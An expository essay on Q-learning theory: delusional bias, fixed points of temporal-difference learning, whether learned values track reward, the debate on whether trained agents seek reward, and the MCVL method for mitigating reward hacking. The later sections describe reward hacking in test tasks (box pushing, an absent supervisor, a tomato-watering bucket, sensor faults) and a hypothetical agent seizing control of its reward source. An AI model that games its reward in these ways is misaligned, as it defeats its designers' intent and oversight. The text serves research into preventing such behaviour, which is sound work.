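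However, d + 1 is only the number of states at which an impossible combination is guaranteed, and much smaller ones can exist. The four-state class has a VC dimension of 2, so the theorem guarantees a conflict among any three states, but s₂ and s₃ conflict by themselves because the same weight sets both values with opposite signs. In a large network, two screens that look almost alike but require different moves could conflict in the same way until training separates them. Being able to represent Q\* does not prevent the problem either. In the example with staying and switching, θ = 0 represents Q\* exactly, but an inconsistent target still drives the weight away from it.

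Lu and colleagues left open in 2018 how often such conflicts arise in practice. The ConQUR experiments give only indirect evidence, because they compared scores without counting how many targets relied on impossible combinations, and they didn't vary the size of the network. Experiments that did vary size had mixed results. Young and Sutton's small DQNs stopped choosing the worse policy when they had four hidden units instead of two, which suggests that extra capacity can remove conflicts. In the 2018 Atari experiments, larger networks with plain Q-learning had unrealistic values more often, though any of several errors could have caused that. A direct test would train networks of several sizes, record the action behind each target, and check whether any single setting of the weights could produce all of those actions. That check is NP-hard for deep networks, so an experimenter would have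 to approximate it.

### Learning the policy directly

A learner can avoid the bias by valuing only policies that it can follow. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's weights in the direction that raises its return. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) present such a method in *PC-PG* and argue that it escapes delusional bias because it learns on-policy. They use the term more broadly than Lu and colleagues do, to mean errors in the function class that repeated Bellman backups amplify.

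PC-PG estimates an action's value by taking the action and then following the current policy, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. The rewards collected add up, on average, to that policy's discounted return. The target contains no maximum and no estimate of a next state's value, so it can't include a reward that depends on an impossible combination of moves. In the four-state example, a learner that compared the returns of its available policies in this way would find 0.5 for advancing from s₄ and 0.3 for leaving it, and its comparison would not include the 2 for advancing everywhere. Policy-class Q-learning gets a similar result from bootstrapped values by searching through the policies in the class.

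Agarwal and colleagues support their argument with a guarantee for a learner that groups similar states and treats each group as a single state. The error of a group is the largest difference between its members in rewards or transition probabilities. Existing guarantees for Q-learning and similar methods limit the loss only to the largest error of any group, divided by (1 − γ)². PC-PG's guarantee limits the loss, apart from sampling error, to the average error over the states that a good policy visits, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ)³. Suppose that γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the only badly formed group has an error of 0.5 and lies where the good policy never goes. The existing guarantees then limit the loss to 50, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 10. PC-PG's guarantee limits the loss to sampling error.

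These are upper limits, so the comparison does not prove that Q-learning would lose anything in this case. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that the difference is real, and that strong guarantees for an imperfect function class require methods that change the policy gradually.

Policy-gradient methods can fail to improve when rewards are rare and the agent always starts in the same state, because an early policy may never reach a reward, and the gradient then gives no direction. PC-PG deals with this by keeping all its past policies, using them to reach varied starting points, and adding a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions. But it needs new runs of each policy it evaluates, whereas a DQN can learn from a buffer of old experience. Su and colleagues note that delusion may not arise in policy-gradient methods or in policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a fixed policy and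 improving it. They still worked on Q-learning because it is so widely used.

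## Do a Q-network's values track reward?

Some of the learned values in the earlier examples were badly wrong, and some grew although every reward was zero. A sceptic could build these failures into a general argument about what the values refer to:

1. The targets that a Q-network learns from consist mostly of its own estimates.
2. The values that training settles on are generally not the expected return of any policy.
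3. Those values depend on the features, the data and the starting weights.
4. Values that depend on such things refer to a construct of the training process, not to reward.

Most of any single target is an estimate, 99 parts in 100 for the looping state at its true value, but that estimate is itself a sum of earlier rewards and whatever remains of the starting guess. When that state's value started at 500, it was 246.4 after 100 backups, of which 63.4 came from rewards and 183 from the guess. After 1,000 backups, the value was about 100, and the guess contributed only about 0.02. The make-up of one target is therefore little evidence of whether the values track reward, which depends on whether the starting guess fades over many backups.

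Training settles on a return of the real task when the values are stored in a table, but usually not when the function class is limited. In the loop between A and B, the one-weight class gave A a value of 1.43 when the true value was 4.74. Each round of backing up and projecting replaced w with 0.4 + 0.72w. The same equation describes a single state that gives a reward of 0.4 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.72. So 1.43 is an exact return, but in a simpler task that the features and the update weighting made out of the real one. The sceptic can say that this simpler task is the construct. Whether that matters depends on how the real rewards enter the simpler task.

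### How the fixed point depends on the rewards

For a fixed policy and linear features there is an exact answer. With φ(s)·w as shorthand for the learned value of state s, the average semi-gradient update given earlier is proportional to

Σ d(s) φ(s) [ r(s) + γφ(s′)·w − φ(s)·w ]

Here r(s) is the average reward on leaving s, and φ(s′) stands for the average features of the next state. Collecting the terms with and without w gives b − Aw, where

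b = Σ d(s) φ(s) r(s)

A = Σ d(s) φ(s) [ φ(s) − γφ(s′) ]ᵀ

The ᵀ turns the bracket into a row, so that A is a square matrix with one row and one column for each feature. Learning can stop only where Aw = b. If A has an inverse, there is one such point:

w = A⁻¹b

The rewards appear only in b, which is a weighted sum of them, so doubling every reward doubles b, the weights and every learned value. If all rewards are zero, the fixed point is zero. This dependence on reward is the main reply to the sceptic. The reward is the only number in the target that comes from outside the network. The environment also supplies the next state, but that only determines which estimate enters the target.

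In the loop between A and B, with equal updates, A is 0.7 and b is half of A's reward plus all of B's. Writing r_A and r_B for the two rewards, the value of state A is

learned: 0.71 r_A + 1.43 r_B

true: 5.26 r_A + 4.74 r_B

The learned value is a weighted sum of the correct rewards, but the weights are wrong. When r_A = 1 and r_B = −0.8, the learned value is −0.43, which has the wrong sign because the true value is 1.47.

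Learned values can also move in the wrong direction when a reward changes. Suppose the function class assigns the value w to A and −w to B. On-policy learning still converges, to w = (r_A − r_B)/3.8. Raising the reward at B lowers the learned value of A, although it raises A's true return. Doubling every reward still doubles every learned value, so the doubling test can't detect this fault. An experimenter has to change rewards one at a time to find it.

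Q-learning keeps part of this result. If every reward doubles, doubling a solution of its projected Bellman equation gives a solution for the new rewards, because the maximum and the best fit both double when their inputs do. The greedy policy stays the same. But adding two sets of rewards no longer adds their values, and reversing the sign of the rewards can change how many solutions the equation has. In the earlier task with one state and values of w and 3w, the equation had no solution when the rewards were 1 and two solutions when they were −1.

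The argument about doubling rewards also applies to a deep network whose last layer is linear. If the rewards double, doubling that layer's weights doubles all the values and TD errors, so an average update of zero stays zero. Each fixed point for the old rewards therefore has a counterpart for the doubled rewards, but training from the same starting weights may not reach it.

An Atari DQN's values follow clipped rewards, so they should not change if a game's designers doubled the points for every event. The clipped rewards would be the same, and so would the screens, apart from the displayed score.

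### When the starting guess survives

The formula for the fixed point leaves out whether learning gets there. With one weight, a starting value of w₀ and a learning rate of η, the weight after n average updates is

w = b/A + (1 − ηA)ⁿ (w₀ − b/A)

The rewards determine b/A, and the other term is what remains of the starting guess. That term shrinks to zero if A is positive and the learning rate is small enough, but grows if A is negative.

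In the example with values w and 2w, A = 1 − 2γ, which is −0.8 for γ = 0.9. That is why the weight diverged, even though the fixed point of 0 is exactly the true value. The reply to the sceptic therefore holds only if the rewards determine the fixed point and training reaches it.

The matrix A can also have no inverse. In the earlier example with no data from s₁, A has a row of zeros, and the starting values determine whatever the one remaining equation does not.

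The cases so far fall into four grades.

| Grade | What happens to the starting guess | Case already worked | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by reward and accurate | Fades | Looping state with its own table entry | 100, from a start of 0 or 500 | 100 |
| Fixed by reward but distorted | Fades | Loop between A and B with one weight | 1.43 and 2.86 | 4.74 and 5.26 |
| Not fixed by reward | Persists | State whose successor has no data | Any number C | 0 |
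| Unbounded | Grows | Values w and 2w, updates only at the first state | Grows by 8% per update | 0 |

A grade applies to a combination of task, function class and data, and a small change in any of these can move a learner to a different grade. In the loop, values are distorted but finite when A receives 73% of the updates, and unbounded when it receives 80%. Some cases fall between grades. In Mehta and Meyn's task with two stable solutions, the rewards narrow the outcome to two sets of values, and the starting weights and early noise determine which set the learner reaches.

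The sceptic's claim about features, data and starting weights thus combines two kinds of dependence. Features and data change the proportions in which rewards enter a value. Dependence on the starting weights means that part of the value does not come from reward. Only the second kind supports the conclusion that the number is the network's own construct. A kitchen scale with the wrong spring is off by an amount that depends on the spring, but its reading still depends on what is in the pan, unlike that of a scale with a jammed pointer.

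The comparison fails for the class with values w and −w. If a scale's reading fell whenever someone added flour, it would respond only to flour, but few people would call the reading a weight. Values can therefore be caused by the rewards without tracking them, and there is no sharp boundary between a distorted estimate and no estimate.

The Atari experiments show only roughly how well a DQN's values track reward. No run in the 2018 experiments diverged without bound, but in 2015 the predicted values exceeded the achieved returns in all 49 games, so "distorted" describes the values better than "accurate". Those experiments compared agents on unchanged rewards, so they don't show whether the rewards determine a DQN's values. An experimenter could test this by training several networks from different starting weights on the same data, then repeating the training with one reward altered. If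 the values differed widely between starting weights, reward would not determine them, however plausible they looked.

### Does the agent seek reward?

A related question in AI safety is whether an agent trained on reward will come to pursue the reward itself at the expense of the task. Such an agent might seize control of whatever issues its rewards. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training does not normally produce this kind of agent. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A reward optimizer need not represent reward explicitly.

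In Turner's account, reward changes a network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash away. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but nothing has reinforced a desire to press it. Pressing it would also make the robot stop caring about trash, which gives it a reason not to.

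One argument for the opposite view relies on convergence theorems, which say that some algorithms reach the optimal policy for their reward. Turner illustrates it with an extremely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. Value iteration carries that reward back, state by state, until the agent sets out to get the drug. He replies that the theorems require an agent to try everything, and that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so he thinks the theorems don't apply to real agents, "even in spirit".

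In September 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without using a model of how the environment works. A DQN is also model-free, but it learns values. Turner had already made this distinction in the essay's comments. When Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described deep reinforcement learning as gradient descent towards policies that earn a lot of reward, Turner replied that this fits basic policy-gradient methods but not DQN. The essay itself says that the choice of algorithm might affect what a trained agent pursues.

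The convergence proof for Q-learning supports Turner's view of the theorems for a reason he does not give. It requires a table of values as well as sufficient exploration, so even perfect exploration would not restore the guarantee for a neural network. But losing the guarantee leaves open whether agents will avoid reward.

Exploration also works differently in off-policy learning, because a Q-learner can learn that an action is rewarded without taking it habitually. A single transition in the buffer, whether from an accident or another agent's log, is enough for backups to start spreading the reward. In the room with two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 10, suppose the designers want the left lever pulled, but there is also a button that gives 20 and ends the episode. Tabular Q-learning with data on all three actions learns a value of 20 for the button and presses it, which makes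 the agent a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, at least in that room. If no recorded transition includes the button, its value stays at the initial guess and the reward of 20 has no influence.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Christiano on this point in the same comments. Christiano expected a policy that chooses whatever leads to reward to score higher than one that completes the task, so gradient descent would tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Byrnes replied that exploration is always incomplete. If reward and task completion coincide in an agent's early experience, he argued, the agent may come to want the task, the reward or both, and an agent that already wants the task may avoid situations that would teach it to want something else. Christiano thought this argument worked only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called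 an extremely strong condition. His objection has some force for a Q-network, because every mismatch between reward and task that reaches the replay buffer becomes part of a target.

### Replies from gwern and Herd

The pseudonymous writer gwern holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms. In the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he extended the claim to policy-gradient training. His example is a choice between two arms, where only the left arm gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to pick left. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the arms, the network keeps picking left, so it is not pursuing reward.

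The same training method can teach a recurrent network, which has a memory, a policy that itself responds to reward, if the network's input includes past rewards and the arms swap during training. After a swap, the network might pick the wrong arm five times, earn nothing, and then change arms even though its weights are frozen. Gwern concludes that no sharp line divides algorithms that optimize reward from those that don't. The result depends on the network, the environment, the amount of data and computing power, and how far training has converged.

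A table of values responds to the swap in a third way. Suppose the left arm's value is 1 and the right arm's is 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and every twentieth pull is an exploratory pull of the right arm. After the swap, each failed pull lowers the left arm's value by 10%, while the first pull of the right arm raises its value to 0.1. The left arm's value falls below 0.1 after 22 failures, so the agent changes arms after about 23 pulls. If training had stopped before the swap, the agent would never change arms. The learning rule ties the values to reward, and the finished table only records the result.

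Seth Herd, who has studied reward learning in the brain, answered for model-based agents, which predict the outcomes of their actions and choose among them. He argues that such agents will optimize reward if they meet two conditions:

- They choose the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards.
- They estimate future rewards fairly accurately.

Herd thinks a more capable agent would optimize reward more strictly. He acknowledges that people sacrifice themselves for others and often say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. He thinks people do optimize reward but do it badly, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each seems. He offers this as theory and says it is not the empirical answer requested in the thread.

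Herd's conditions are useful for a DQN even though it has no model of its environment. Its greedy rule meets the first condition by design, provided that the learned values are estimates of future reward. The results on fixed points address whether those estimates are accurate. In the roulette experiment, an agent that always chose the action with the highest learned value would have lost money.

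Another contributor to the thread said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, evaluates a move by combining a learned value function with simulated games played to the end, whose results count as the reward. A DQN has no such check when it acts. It chooses the action with the highest predicted value, and actual rewards can correct its predictions only through further training.

"The values predict reward" and "the agent seeks reward" can each be true without the other. Sutton and colleagues' prediction demons estimate rewards under a policy they do not control, so their accuracy does not show that anything is seeking reward. Conversely, the network that valued the levers at 0.2 and 0.1 predicted both returns badly and still picked the better lever. The fixed-point results apply directly to prediction, but they apply to reward-seeking only when an agent acts on its values, and only for rewards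 reached in training.

These results also count against part of Turner's view, as applied to Q-learning. He says that reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule than as a measure of how good outcomes are, and that this should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. Q-learning does compute local updates, but its reward enters the target as an amount to predict. For linear features, the fixed point preserves sums and multiples of those amounts. Reward here acts as both reinforcement and a measure of outcomes, though the distorted cases show that training may not preserve that measure accurately.

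### Letting current values judge new rewards

When the reward is wrong, values that track it closely can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured reward while doing worse at what its designers intended. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns current utility optimization, an old idea from AI safety, into a working method. The idea is that an agent should judge a proposed change to itself by the values it holds before the change. The paper's method, MCVL, treats each new transition as a proposed change.

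MCVL wraps an ordinary off-policy learner, either double DQN or TD3. Besides the value network Q it trains a reward model R̂ to predict observed rewards. When a new transition arrives, it does the following:

1. Compare the observed reward with the prediction of R̂. If they nearly agree, store the transition and carry on.
2. Otherwise, copy the networks twice. Train one copy for a set number of steps on the replay buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition.
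3. Run both resulting policies from the same kinds of starting state, and score them with the current R̂ and Q, which stay frozen.
4. Store the transition if adding it does not lower the score. Otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

The score of a run is n predicted rewards plus a bootstrapped value:

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee in terms of the intended return. If the average score of each policy is within ε of its intended return, MCVL rejects any transition whose inclusion would lower that return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With exact dynamics and enough runs, ε is at most

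(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest value error)

With γ = 0.99, a reward-model error of 0.01 and a value error of 10, the bound on ε falls from 9.1 for runs of 10 steps to 4.3 for runs of 100 steps, because longer runs depend less on the bootstrapped value. Both errors are measured against the intended reward, which the agent never observes. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller than 2ε, since the same frozen networks score both policies and many of their errors cancel in the comparison.

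The method needs seed data without any hacking, or it cannot tell progress from exploitation. For four grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in safe versions of the tasks with the loophole removed. For three simulated robots, random actions were enough, because they rarely trigger the false reward.

| Task | False reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5 each time the agent presses it, but doing so repeatedly moves a box the wrong way |
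| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes worthless rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Holding a robot arm in a small region for 15 frames pays 50 once |
| Ant | A simulated sensor fault pays a bonus for hard contact at speed |
| HalfCheetah | A simulated sensor fault pays a bonus for a low front end at speed |

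Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while MCVL ended up close to an agent trained on the intended reward in all seven tasks. A policy frozen after pretraining did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL's agents had kept learning. The ordinary learners' behaviour is also relevant to Turner's question, because these value-based agents chose reward over the intended task once they had found a way to get it. That doesn't refute his essay, which he limited to policy-gradient methods. It also doesn't show whether the agents were after reward or had only learned to press a particular cell. Testing that would require changing the payoff after training had stopped.

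A version of MCVL that compared the policy before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value network ranks the new behaviour higher, and by then the values and the reward model both score it highly. The values are therefore useful for checking a new reward only before training has updated them to reflect it. Other variants also did worse in Box Moving. Discarding every surprising reward removed useful information, and replacing rejected rewards with large penalties made the forecasts less reliable.

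When Opryshko and colleagues removed the forecasts and trained only on a frozen reward model's predictions, the agent matched the one with the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection may therefore come from a reward model that never learned the false reward. The forecasts mattered where the reward model had errors. Without them, the agent hacked the reward in Absent Supervisor, and in one Ant run the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the robot's performance collapsed.

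MCVL needed pretraining to avoid reward hacking. In Box Moving, it behaved like the ordinary learner without pretraining, some runs avoided hacking after 100 pretraining steps, and all did after 300. The checks slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. Most scoring runs used the true environment dynamics, and only Box Moving tested a learned substitute. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when the scoring model showed which tomatoes were really watered, because the bucket would otherwise have made the judge's scores wrong too.

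By design, MCVL's values do not track all of the observed reward. If the false reward in Box Moving rose from 5 to 50, the agent would probably still reject the transitions that led it to exploit the cell, and its values would hardly change. They would depend on the rewards it had accepted, which in turn depend on the seed data. Opryshko and colleagues point to the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, where an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model had already learned to predict high reward for the boosts, MCVL would accept the transitions that taught the agent to circle.
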